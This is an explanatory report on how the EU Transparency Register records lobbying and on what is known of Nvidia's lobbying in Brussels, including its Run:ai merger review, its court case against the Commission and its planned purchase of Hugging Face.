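# Nvidia's EU Transparency Register entry and its lobbying in Brussels on AI

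## How the EU Transparency Register works

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train and run AI models. The European Union regulates the companies that buy those chips and funds the computing sites that use them. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, also decides whether some of Nvidia's acquisitions may go ahead.

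Nvidia declares its lobbying in the EU Transparency Register, a public database in which organisations that seek to influence the EU institutions give their aims, staff and spending. The European Parliament and the Commission set up a joint register in 2011. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, became a full partner under the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021). A secretariat of officials from all three institutions runs the register day to day, under a board of their secretaries-general. The register holds more than 17,500 organisations, over 8,250 of them companies and trade associations, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) by the German campaign group LobbyControl and the Brussels group Corporate Europe Observatory.

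### A condition of access

The 2021 agreement has the word "mandatory" in its title, while the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* describe registration as voluntary, and both descriptions are accurate. The agreement binds only the three institutions, so a company that lobbies without registering breaks no law. But the institutions agreed to refuse certain kinds of access to anyone outside the register, a principle they call conditionality.

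Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), writing on behalf of the secretariat in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, describe which activities require registration. At the Commission, only registered organisations may meet commissioners, members of their private offices (cabinets) or managers, and lobbyists must be registered to sit on an expert group. At the Council, registration is required for meetings with the secretary-general and directors-general, and for briefings and speaking slots at public events. The Parliament requires registration for an access pass and issues 6,000 to 7,000 passes a year. Organisations must also register to speak at its hearings, take part in informal groupings of its members (MEPs) or meet its managers.

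The rule against meeting unregistered lobbyists is only a recommendation for MEPs and for Commission staff below management level, who often draft the texts.

A corporate group registers once for all its subsidiaries, but a joint venture needs its own entry. The register covers lobbying regardless of where or how it takes place, so a video call from California counts the same as a meeting in Brussels.

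### The fields of an entry

An entry begins with contact details and a statement of aims of up to 1,000 characters. Registrants then choose whose interests they represent, which determines the financial data they must report. Companies and trade associations estimate their lobbying costs. Consultancies and law firms declare what each client pays them for lobbying. Organisations without commercial interests, such as most NGOs, report their entire budget, though lobbying may be only a small part of it. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* page, part of a database run by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, therefore warns against comparing companies with NGOs.

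Registrants then list the EU files they try to influence. Under the guidelines, they should name particular laws and proposals, since a term like "digital policy" is too vague. They also describe related campaigns, events and position papers.

The registrant counts everyone who takes part in lobbying, including interns and volunteers, and records whether each person spends 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their working time on it. The register converts these shares into full-time equivalents (FTE). In the guidelines' example, three employees lobby for 40, 20 and 10 hours in a 40-hour week, which adds up to 70 hours, or 1.75 FTE.

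Declared lobbying costs include pay, a share of office expenses, campaigns and events, travel, outsourced work, membership fees and any other lobbying expenses. Registrants publish only the range into which the total falls. The ranges are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, €250,000 wide from there to €3 million, and €500,000 wide from there to €7 million. The top range is €10 million or more.

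These costs are for the last financial year for which the registrant has closed its accounts. Registrants must update their entries every 12 months, but each has its own deadline, so two entries read on the same day can cover different years. If a company's accounts follow the calendar year and it updates its entry in November 2026, it will report its 2025 spending, and that figure may remain until November 2027.

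Registrants list the associations and networks they belong to or sponsor for lobbying purposes. They also name each consultancy or law firm that lobbied for them and give a cost range for each. For firms hired in the current year, they give only the name. They must also declare EU grants towards their operating costs, but not income from public contracts.

A few items in an entry are added automatically, including seats on Commission expert groups, meetings with senior Commission officials and the names of people with Parliament passes. Registrants supply the rest, as Corporate Europe Observatory stressed to journalists in *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025).

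### What counts as lobbying

The agreement covers any activity meant to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. This includes meetings and replies to consultations, as well as less direct methods such as opinion polls, open letters, commissioned research and grassroots campaigns.

Article 4 of the agreement excludes several activities that are important to a company like Nvidia. It leaves out legal advice that helps a client comply with existing law, and lawyers' work defending a client's rights in administrative proceedings. It also leaves out submissions by a party or third party in a legal or administrative procedure under EU law, and meetings held as part of one. The agreement does not mention mergers by name, but the guidelines give "competition, State aid or trade proceedings" as examples, and a merger review is a competition proceeding. The merging company's filings, lawyers'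 fees and meetings with case officials therefore stay out of the register, as do those of a rival that formally asks the Commission to block the deal. The same law firm would have to register if it lobbied for a client on a new bill.

The register's definition of lobbying also excludes answers to an EU institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise, and submissions under an EU contract or grant agreement. For example, a chip company is not lobbying under this definition when it answers a Commission official's question about computing capacity.

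### A worked example

Suppose a company has three employees who lobby the EU, two for half their time and one for a quarter, which makes 1.25 full-time equivalents (FTE). Each employee costs €120,000 a year in pay and benefits and €8,000 in office expenses. The company also hires a lobbying consultancy and belongs to a trade association that devotes 60% of its work to lobbying. In the same year, a law firm represents the company in the merger review of one of its acquisitions.

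| Item | Company pays | Enters the declared total |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of the three employees | €360,000 | €150,000 |
| Their office expenses | €24,000 | €10,000 |
| Lobbying consultancy | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Trade association fee | €50,000 | €30,000 |
| Travel and events for lobbying | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Law firm in the merger review | €400,000 | €0 |
| Total | €909,000 | €265,000 |

The register publishes the amount as a range, €200,000–299,999. The consultancy declares its fee as revenue in its own entry, which the rules allow, so adding the two entries together counts the fee twice.

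In the second year, a fourth employee starts spending a quarter of her time on lobbying. The total rises by 12% to €297,000 but stays in the same range, while the FTE figure rises to 1.5. In the third year, the consultancy raises its fee by €5,000, which brings the total to €302,000 and moves the entry to the "€300,000–399,999" range. A reader who compares the lower ends of the two ranges finds a 50% rise, although the actual rise was under 2%. LobbyControl makes this kind of comparison when it describes a drop in the food company Danone's declaration, from €400,000–499,999 to €50,000–99,999, as a fall to one eighth. That is correct for the lower ends of the ranges, but comparing the upper ends gives a fall to one fifth.

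### Which meetings the institutions publish

The Commission's list of meetings is separate from the declarations and in one respect a better source, because officials compile it rather than lobbyists. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) requires commissioners to publish, within two weeks, the date, place and subject of every meeting that they or their cabinets hold with lobbyists, and the names of the organisations present. Since 1 January 2025 they must also publish minutes with the main points and positions. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) places the same duties on all Commission managers down to head of unit.

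Previously, only commissioners, cabinets and directors-general had to publish their meetings, about 400 people according to The Good Lobby, a campaign group. The new rule added some 1,100 officials, Kergueno (2025) reported in *New data, more corporate access* for Transparency International EU. He counted 5,813 meetings between December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission's term. Much of that increase must come from the wider rule, but the two totals don't show how much. For a single company, too, more published meetings in 2025 than in 2024 may mean only that more officials had to publish them. A fair comparison would count only meetings with commissioners, cabinets and directors-general in both years.

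Under the agreement, the register need not include the cost of a meeting about a pending merger case. Both decisions repeat the agreement's exclusions, so the list need not include the meeting either.

The Parliament publishes less detail. MEPs must disclose scheduled meetings with lobbyists that relate to parliamentary business. The Good Lobby found that many of the descriptions are vague, "exchange of views" being a common one, and that MEPs often fail to link a meeting to the lobbyist's register entry, so a search by entry will miss some meetings. Since 1 September 2025, a decision of the European Parliament (2025) has required the Parliament's managers to declare their scheduled meetings within 30 days, but it does not require minutes.

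Most outsiders reach these data through two databases. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl run LobbyFacts, which copies the register daily, adds the Commission's meetings and keeps old versions of entries back to 2012. The two groups say this archive is available nowhere else, although the register's guidelines refer readers to the EU's open data portal for earlier declarations. Any errors in the official sources also appear in LobbyFacts. Integrity Watch EU also updates daily, but it counts a meeting once for each organisation that attends. A meeting with five companies counts as five, so its totals will be higher than the actual number of meetings.

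### The dispute over data quality

Campaigners' main complaint is that nobody properly checks what registrants declare. LobbyControl cites the European Biogas Association, which declared 12 full-time equivalent lobbyists, a budget of €50,000–99,999 and, in the same entry, €156,000 in payments to outside lobbying firms. The payments alone exceed the budget, so the figures cannot all be right, yet they had been public since at least November 2025.

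Some registrants also overstate their spending. Of 189 companies and associations that declared €1 million or more, the campaigners excluded 16 because they thought the sums implausibly high. In 2025 they had complained about entries that looked too high or too low, which led to changes worth €47.7 million. Nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported, but the additions came to only €2.45 million, while reductions made up €23.1 million and removed entries another €22.2 million. The complaint covered hand-picked cases, so these proportions are weak evidence about the register as a whole. Still, they fit poorly with the campaigners' emphasis on under-reporting, and a suspicious figure could be too high or too low.

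The secretariat checks entries. Navarro and colleagues report that it examined 4,441 existing registrations in 2024 but only a little over 1,800 in 2025 up to mid-November, in a year when new applications took up more than 6,000 checks. The 2025 figure is roughly one existing entry in ten. The secretariat had 10 full-time staff in 2022, according to *The Transparency Register*, a commentary by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

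The register's secretariat can remove a registrant, bar it from returning for up to two years and publish the measure, but it cannot impose a fine. Under the agreement's third annex, a registrant that faces a complaint about inaccurate data and corrects its entry within 20 working days stays on the register, and the secretariat closes the case. A company that understates its spending therefore risks little more than having to correct the figure if someone notices.

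The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that lobbyists can easily bypass the register's rules, as Noestlinger (2024) reported for Reuters. Its recommendations included better data checks and the publication of unscheduled meetings. The European Ombudsman found that the register's secretariat had committed maladministration by failing to carry out meaningful investigations, according to the auditors' announcement, reproduced by CDE Almería, a documentation centre in Spain. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl want a register based on binding law, which would make fines possible. The Parliament also asked for this in 2021, while welcoming the present agreement, according to a summary on Parltrack, a site that follows its work.

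The institutions reject much of this. In the EU Transparency Register's *Note on the concrete actions taken by the Secretariat*, its officials told the Ombudsman that their investigations are "thorough and meaningful". The Council of the EU's secretariat refused the auditors' recommendation on unscheduled meetings, arguing in part that it touched on political choices. In the 2025 review, national delegations endorsed the verdict of a "well-working register" and saw no need to revise the agreement, according to the Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025). That verdict rested on an assessment by the register's own secretariat. In the institutions' favour, the 2025 meeting rules put far more on the public record than before, but they do not test the staff and cost figures that companies declare.

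## What Nvidia declares about its lobbying in Brussels

Nvidia Corporation is in the EU Transparency Register. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, declared an introductory meeting with the company on 18 February 2025, and the record links to Nvidia's register entry, according to MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026), which republishes the Parliament's meeting data. Neither that entry nor Nvidia's LobbyFacts page was accessible during research, so this section lacks the company's current cost range, staff, Parliament passes, listed files, memberships, consultancies and number of Commission meetings. Other sources give an upper limit for its declared costs, document some of its meetings and report its lobbying figures for Germany and the United States.

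### A ceiling on the declared costs

In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner group ranked the ten technology companies with the highest declared lobbying costs in Brussels. Together the ten declared €49 million, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* for Euronews. The list included Intel and Samsung but not Nvidia. The lowest of the ten declared €2 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. If the two groups used the lower end of each company's declared range, as they did in their 2026 lobby league, Nvidia's range at that time began at €2 million or less, possibly far less.

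The 2026 league lists registrants that declared at least €1 million as of 11 May 2026. Its text doesn't mention Nvidia, but Nvidia could still be in the league, because LobbyControl counts 23 technology companies and associations in it and the text discusses only seven of the companies by name. The full dataset, which the groups publish separately, would show whether Nvidia declared at least €1 million.

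The table gives the lower end of each company's range. The 2020 figures follow from the increases that LobbyControl reports.

| Company | 2020 | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €4.25 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €7 million | €9 million |
| Apple | €2 million | €7 million | €8 million |
| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million | €7 million |
| Qualcomm | €1.25 million | €4.5 million | €4.5 million |
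| Intel | no figure | about €2–3 million | no figure |
| Nvidia | no figure | €2 million or less | no figure |

Intel's figure for October 2025 is deduced from the top ten's total. Google declared €4.5 million, and together with the first five companies in the table it accounts for €40 million of the €49 million total. The other four, including Intel, therefore declared about €9 million between them. Each declared at least €2 million, so none can have declared much more than €3 million.

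Qualcomm and Intel are the closest comparisons, since both design chips. Qualcomm declared at least twice as much as Nvidia in October 2025. Intel's declaration for 2022 gives an idea of the team that a company declaring about €2 million may have. It listed spending of €2,000,000–2,249,999 and 14 lobbyists, equal to 12.5 full-time staff, according to LobbyFacts' *Intel Corporation*. Intel also had six Parliament passes and 62 high-level Commission meetings on record.

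The October 2025 study put the whole digital industry's declared lobbying costs at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The 2026 league's total is only €73 million because it leaves out everyone below €1 million. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 890 full-time lobbyists, 437 of whom held Parliament passes. The number of lobbyists rose 27% from 699 in 2023, while spending rose 34%.

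### Meetings with commissioners and MEPs

Several of Nvidia's known contacts with commissioners took place in California. Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the company's headquarters in Santa Clara in 2023, according to Verdict, a business news site. Mobile World Live's *EC's Vestager to meet with US tech CEOs* reported that the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, planned to meet Huang and the heads of Apple, Alphabet and Broadcom on a two-day trip in January 2024.

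Vestager's meeting did take place, and the Commission has minutes of it. A Bloomberg journalist requested all documents on the meeting in March 2024, but the Commission's competition department refused, according to the correspondence in Stolton (2024), *Nvidia Meeting*. The refusal came from the unit that handles mergers in information technology and media. In May, two Politico journalists asked for papers on the same meeting and on seven others that Vestager or her cabinet had held, mostly with AI companies and trade associations. The Commission's Secretariat-General handled this request and released the minutes, along with emails about Nvidia's meeting request, according to the file list in Gennet (2024), *Meetings*.

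Since January 2025, journalists should no longer need such requests to obtain minutes. The trip to California by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, is a good test of this. The Commission said in advance that she would meet senior Nvidia representatives, but this does not show that the meeting took place. If the Commission's list has no record of it, either the meeting fell through, one of the register's exclusions applied, or the list is incomplete.

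The missing register links that The Good Lobby found in the Parliament's records could hide some of Nvidia's meetings. McNamara had declared 187 meetings by May 2026, and MP of the Week could identify the organisation in the register for only 49% of them. Some of the other meetings were also with registered organisations. For example, his list marks Meta as "not in register" on 4 June 2025 but as registered on 21 July.

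McNamara later became the Parliament's rapporteur (the member who drafts its position) for the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act. He declared 19 meetings in that role between February and April 2026, including with OpenAI, IBM and Adobe. None is listed as being with Nvidia, although one record on the page lacks the organisation's name. Nvidia may still have reached him through a trade association, or spoken to other MEPs.

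US technology companies together held 699 meetings with 243 MEPs in the months after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to The Parliament's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*. The total includes no separate figure for Nvidia.

### Staff in Brussels

Nvidia has advertised at least two government affairs posts in Belgium. One advertisement was for a manager in Brussels who would support the company's "engagement with EU government entities" and research AI legislation. The other, *Senior Government Affairs Manager*, was for a remote post in the team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The manager would build the company's profile and help it anticipate regulatory risks. Neither advertisement gives the size of the team, and Nvidia could have been filling either post to replace someone who had left.

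The headcount of Nvidia's Belgian subsidiary is also a poor guide to how many people lobby the EU for the company. Nvidia set up the subsidiary in February 2023, and it had 15.2 full-time equivalent employees in 2024, according to *Nvidia Technologies Belgium(SRL)*, a page in the business directory Companyweb. Its main registered activity is computer programming, so many of those employees may have nothing to do with lobbying. Any staff who lobby the EU from Berlin or California belong in Nvidia's register entry but would not be on the Belgian payroll.

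### The German and American figures

Germany has its own register for lobbying of the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government. Nvidia's German subsidiary declared lobbying spending of €200,001–210,000 for the financial year from February 2025 to January 2026, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Two people, including its managing director, lobby for it, and their work totals 1.10 full-time equivalents. The subsidiary lists nine memberships, including the digital association Bitkom, the car industry association VDA and the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany.

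According to Lobbyregister's *Halbleiter/Chip-Forschungs- und Weiterbildungsstrategie* (2025), Nvidia also uses outside lobbyists from the consultancy FTI Consulting. The firm declared a contract with Nvidia to arrange meetings about AI rules with German officials and members of the Bundestag, and assigned three people to the work.

Nvidia's declared lobbying costs in Germany work out at €182,000 to €191,000 per full-time lobbyist, compared with €160,000 to €180,000 for Intel in Brussels in 2022. The German figure therefore looks plausible, unlike the biogas association's entry, although a company that understated both its costs and its staff could produce a similar figure.

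The German entry also lists three grants that Nvidia's subsidiary received from the European Commission in the same financial year, worth between €140,003 and €170,000 in total. Two were for AI-based radio receivers for 6G mobile networks and one was for visualising earth observation data. German rules require companies to list public grants above €10,000, whereas the only grants the EU register covers are those towards operating costs.

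In the United States, Nvidia reports its lobbying spending every quarter. It spent $3.46 million in the first three quarters of 2025, including $1.9 million in the third, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress. Legis1 gives this as the total for 2025, but Nvidia reported another $1.46 million for the fourth quarter, according to the investor data service Quiver Quantitative. The two figures add up to $4.92 million, which matches the $4.9 million reported for the year in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia reported $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026 in its filing of 20 April.

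This spending is still modest for a company of Nvidia's size. Meta spent $26.29 million on US lobbying in 2025, Amazon $17.89 million and Microsoft $9.36 million.

The German and American sums cannot stand in for the missing EU figure, because the three systems differ in whom they cover and how companies report:

| | EU | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions lobbied | Commission, Parliament, Council | Bundestag and federal government | Congress and federal government |
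| Reporting period | Last closed financial year | Financial year | Quarter |
| Form of the figure | Range at least €100,000 wide from €100,000 upwards | Range €10,000 wide | Single sum |
| Nvidia's latest figure | Range starting at €2 million or less (October 2025) | €200,001–210,000 (February 2025 to January 2026) | $1.29 million (first quarter of 2026) |

What companies report in the German and EU registers can also overlap. Nvidia's German subsidiary lists EU legislation and the EU single market among its 19 fields of interest. German ministers vote on EU laws in the Council, so a company can influence those laws by lobbying in Berlin. The cost of meeting a German ministry about the AI Act belongs in the German register, whether or not Nvidia also counts it in the EU register.

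Some shareholders find even the American disclosures too scattered, because they must search federal and state records separately. In a resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, they ask for figures on the lobbying that Nvidia pays for through trade associations. The resolution concerns federal and state lobbying, so these figures would not cover lobbying in Brussels.

### Has Nvidia's lobbying grown?

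Nvidia's declared lobbying spending has grown in Germany and the United States, from a small base. The German subsidiary declared €30,001–40,000 for February 2021 to January 2022, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). Its latest figure is five to seven times as high, but is still only enough to pay for little more than one full-time lobbyist. Staff numbers are not comparable over that period because the earlier form recorded the number of employees and the current one records full-time equivalents.

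Nvidia's spending on lobbying in the United States rose sevenfold in a year, from about $0.7 million in 2024. Quarterly spending has fallen since the third quarter of 2025, but the $1.29 million for early 2026 is well above the average of $0.78 million a quarter in the first half of 2025. Nvidia had five in-house lobbyists and several outside firms in Washington in 2025, according to Legis1. In June 2026 it hired Bruce Andrews, formerly Intel's head of government affairs, to lead its Washington office (Cherney, 2026, *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs, sources say*, Reuters).

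The evidence that Nvidia's lobbying in Brussels has grown is indirect. The rise in Germany, the advertised posts and the 56% increase in the digital industry's declared lobbying costs since 2021 make it likely that Nvidia spends more in Brussels than it did a few years ago. The surge in the United States is weaker evidence, because much of the pressure on Nvidia in Washington comes from bills to restrict its chip exports to China, which have no direct counterpart in its Brussels work. The few documented meetings are too small and haphazard a sample to show a trend.

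Old versions of Nvidia's entry on LobbyFacts can be used to test the claim of growth. A rise in both the cost range and the full-time equivalents over several financial years would be good evidence, but a move to the next cost range alone would not. Comparisons with other companies also need a check of the financial years. If Nvidia uses the same financial year in Brussels as in Germany, its figure for the year to January 2026 covers almost the same months as another company's figure for 2025.

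## Nvidia's dealings with EU lawmakers and merger officials

The EU Transparency Register does not require companies to say how they want the laws they list to be changed. Germany's register has space for a short description of these aims, and Nvidia gives its position on the AI Act in one of its German filings. There is far more evidence of Nvidia's position on merger control, because the company has taken the Commission to court over it.

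### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act regulates AI systems and models, so it affects Nvidia's chip sales only indirectly. It applies to the company mainly because Nvidia also releases models. Nvidia says it has more than 500 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many are presumably too specialised to qualify as general-purpose models, the only kind for which the Act sets separate duties.

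Since August 2025, the AI Act has required a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the models pose a systemic risk. Nvidia's obligations therefore depend on the licence and capabilities of each model.

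Providers can also sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. Those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission's published list of signatories would show whether Nvidia has signed.

Nvidia's German subsidiary states its position on the EU's AI Act in one sentence in Lobbyregister's *Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). It supports a swift German implementation that helps the single market, with a view to AI's potential for innovation. As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state, but each country still has to set penalties and choose the authorities that enforce it. Nvidia's request concerns those national choices, and it asks for no change to the Act itself.

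On the same day in May 2024, the subsidiary also declared support in principle for the German government's AI action plan, according to Lobbyregister's *KI-Strategie und KI-Aktionsplan* (2024). Both statements are so general that few companies in the industry would object. Nvidia may have been more specific in any meetings on AI rules that FTI Consulting arranged for it in Berlin.

The filing on the AI Act became inactive on 3 November 2025, about two weeks before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Most of these duties fall on the companies that build or use such systems, many of which are Nvidia's customers. The German filing does not show whether Nvidia supports the delay, because a company can want the national authorities in place early and still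 want the duties to start later. McNamara, the Parliament's rapporteur, was still meeting lobbyists about the proposal in April 2026.

### Cloud rules and chip rules

The Cloud and AI Development Act raises the question of whether public bodies should favour European cloud providers or exclude others from some contracts. Supporters of such limits point out that American law can require American providers to hand over data or cut off a customer. They also want public contracts to help European providers grow. Opponents expect higher prices and less choice, and argue that encryption and other technical safeguards can protect the data regardless of who runs the service.

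A limit on cloud providers would affect Nvidia differently from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A European provider that takes a contract from an American rival still needs chips, and it will probably buy many of them from Nvidia, possibly more than the American company would have. In ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), a submission to the Commission, nine civil society groups noted that Amazon, Google and Meta were developing their own chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Few European cloud companies could afford to do the same.

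Suppose a ministry needs computing services that require 1,000 AI chips. An American provider would use 300 chips of its own design and 700 from Nvidia, while a European provider would use 1,000 from Nvidia. The table shows Nvidia's sales under three invented rules.

| Rule | Nvidia chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, and the American provider wins | 700 | 300 |
| Only European cloud providers may bid | 1,000 | 0 |
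| Only European providers may bid, and 20% of the chips must be of European design | 800 | 200 |

In this example, the limit on providers raises Nvidia's sales by 43%, and the additional rule on chips removes two thirds of that gain. Nvidia would do less well if European providers charged so much more that the ministry bought less computing. It would also lose business wherever it sells cloud services itself. The effect depends largely on whether the law's definition of a European service covers hardware, including Nvidia's chips, or only ownership and the location of data.

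Because of this difference, a trade association's position on the Cloud and AI Development Act is poor evidence of Nvidia's. An association that represents large American cloud companies has good reason to oppose limits on non-European providers, but Nvidia could profit from them.

Chips Act 2.0 is closer to Nvidia's main business. The 2023 law mostly supports chip factories and research, and lets the Commission monitor supply. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, above all TSMC in Taiwan, so factory subsidies benefit it only indirectly. A revised law would affect Nvidia more if it paid for European AI chip designs or gave them preference in publicly funded data centres. Paying for designs would strengthen Nvidia's competitors over several years, while Nvidia could lose orders straight away if European chips were given preference.

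The Commission publishes consultation replies under the senders' names, so any reply from Nvidia on either law would show what it requested.

### The Run:ai review

Nvidia's best-documented dealings with the Commission concern its $700 million purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai. Run:ai makes orchestration software, which divides a pool of GPUs among waiting tasks. The Commission approved the purchase unconditionally on 20 December 2024 (Van Campenhout, 2024, *EU approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*, Reuters).

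The deal fell below the turnover thresholds for an ordinary EU review because Run:ai had almost no revenue. It also fell below Italy's thresholds. But the Italian competition authority can "call in" a smaller deal that it considers a concrete risk to competition, and it ordered the companies to notify this one. It then asked the Commission to take the case under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer deals below the EU thresholds. The Commission accepted on 31 October 2024, according to its announcement in EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*.

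Nvidia notified the deal to the Commission on 15 November. In early December the nine civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, the Open Markets Institute and the Dutch research centre SOMO, asked for an in-depth investigation. They put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 88% and made two main objections.

ARTICLE 19 and the other groups expected Nvidia to withhold Run:ai's software from competing chip makers. Orchestration software gets more work out of each GPU, so withholding it would give Nvidia's chips an advantage over those of AMD or Intel. Nvidia had announced that it would make the software open source, but the groups gave this little weight because a company can attach restrictive terms to open software or close it again later.

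The groups also feared that Nvidia would sell the software and chips as a package. They saw a precedent in CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, which works only with Nvidia GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave already used Nvidia's chips and CUDA, and had recently added Run:ai. If most customers bought all three together, a competitor would have to match the whole package.

The Commission agreed with the groups about Nvidia's power, finding that it "likely holds a dominant position" in the world market for data centre GPUs, but disagreed about what Nvidia could do with Run:ai. The two companies did not compete, so the Commission examined whether Nvidia could make its GPUs work badly with other orchestration software, or make Run:ai's software work badly with other companies' GPUs. It concluded that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its GPUs less compatible, because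 widely used tools keep them compatible with other software. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. On Run:ai's software, the Commission found that the company had no significant market position and that customers could buy similar programs or write their own.

This is a good answer to the concern that Nvidia would withhold the software, since losing access to a minor product would do AMD or Intel little harm, but it is less convincing on bundling. If Nvidia included Run:ai with its GPUs at no extra charge, other programs could remain fully compatible and still lose their customers. Run:ai's small market position made that unlikely in the short term, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen after several years of Nvidia's backing. The announcement summarises a longer decision, which may address this.

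In its statement *European Commission*, ARTICLE 19 said it "deeply regrets" the approval. The accusation in its headline, that the Commission refused to investigate the merger, is only partly fair. The Commission declined to open an in-depth investigation, but it used all 25 working days of the ordinary first phase and questioned Run:ai's competitors.

### Nvidia's court case against the Commission

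Three weeks after winning approval, Nvidia sued the Commission in the EU's General Court. It is contesting the decision of 31 October 2024 to accept Italy's request, not the approval, and wants the Commission to pay its legal costs. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025) summarises Nvidia's two arguments.

The main one relies on a September 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court against the Commission. The Commission had agreed to review the American gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a maker of cancer tests, after referrals from countries that had no power to review the deal under their own merger laws. The court held that Article 22 did not allow this. Less than four weeks later, Italy asked the Commission to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. The Commission considered the request valid because Italy did have the power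 to review that deal under its own law.

Nvidia replies that a call-in power of this kind hardly differs from having no threshold at all. It says the Italian power is loosely defined and discretionary, and that the authority uses it after the event, so a company cannot know in advance whether it must notify a deal. Nvidia's lawyers told the judges that the referral was another "unlawful attempt" by the Commission to extend its powers, according to MLex's *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’...*, a report on the court hearing.

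Nvidia also argues that Italy made its request too late. Article 22 gives a country 15 working days to make a request, counted from notification or, if no notification is required, from the day it learns of the deal. The dispute is therefore likely to depend on which event started that period.

Boyce and Crofts (2025) reported in *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* that Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, had obtained permission to support Nvidia in court. Italy, France, Spain, five other EU countries and Norway are supporting the Commission. Nvidia and its supporters do not have to declare their spending on the case in the lobbying register.

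The judges heard the case over two days in March 2026, according to *Catch Me If You Can Part II*, an analysis by the American law firm Weil. They had not ruled as of 18 June 2026. The Run:ai purchase stands whatever they decide, but Nvidia could win a limit on the Commission's power to review its future purchases of companies with little revenue.

That limit would help Nvidia less than it may seem, because countries with call-in powers could still review such deals themselves even if they could no longer refer them to the Commission. By Weil's count, nine EU countries have these powers, and several others plan to introduce or extend them. Geoffrey Gray, a senior Irish official, said separate reviews would be a "huge headache", with different authorities examining the same deal at different times (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*).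 National authorities can also investigate some completed mergers as an abuse of a dominant position, which the Commission has found Nvidia probably holds.

However, the lawsuit may already have helped companies in Nvidia's position. Weil notes that the Commission accepted no other referral based on a national call-in power in the 18 months after the Run:ai referral. The firm finds this unsurprising while the case is pending, but national authorities may also have had few suitable deals to refer.

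### The purchase of Hugging Face

On 2 September 2026, Nvidia signed an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Shareholders are to receive about $11.9 billion of this, according to *Nvidia officially buys key AI platform, deal to close in 2027*, which draws on Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. Up to $1 billion is for shares to retain employees. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that in early December Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

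Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times the company's annualised revenue of $150 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calls the deal Nvidia's largest acquisition, nearly twice the $6.9 billion it paid for the network equipment maker Mellanox. Hajdari (2026), in *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, calls it the second-largest. She may be counting Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with the chip designer Groq, in which Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives but did not buy the company.

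Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and keep supporting other companies' chips, and that developers will not need Nvidia hardware to build on the platform or deploy models through it. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects this promise to become the central issue in the competition reviews.

The Commission may not be able to review the deal. The main EU test requires at least two of the companies to each have more than €250 million in EU revenue, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about €130 million. An alternative test requires more than €100 million in the EU, including more than €25 million in each of at least three member states. Hugging Face would meet it only if more than three quarters of its revenue came from the EU. Ossowski writes in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face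 boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* that half of Hugging Face's employees work in Paris, but the tests depend on where its customers are.

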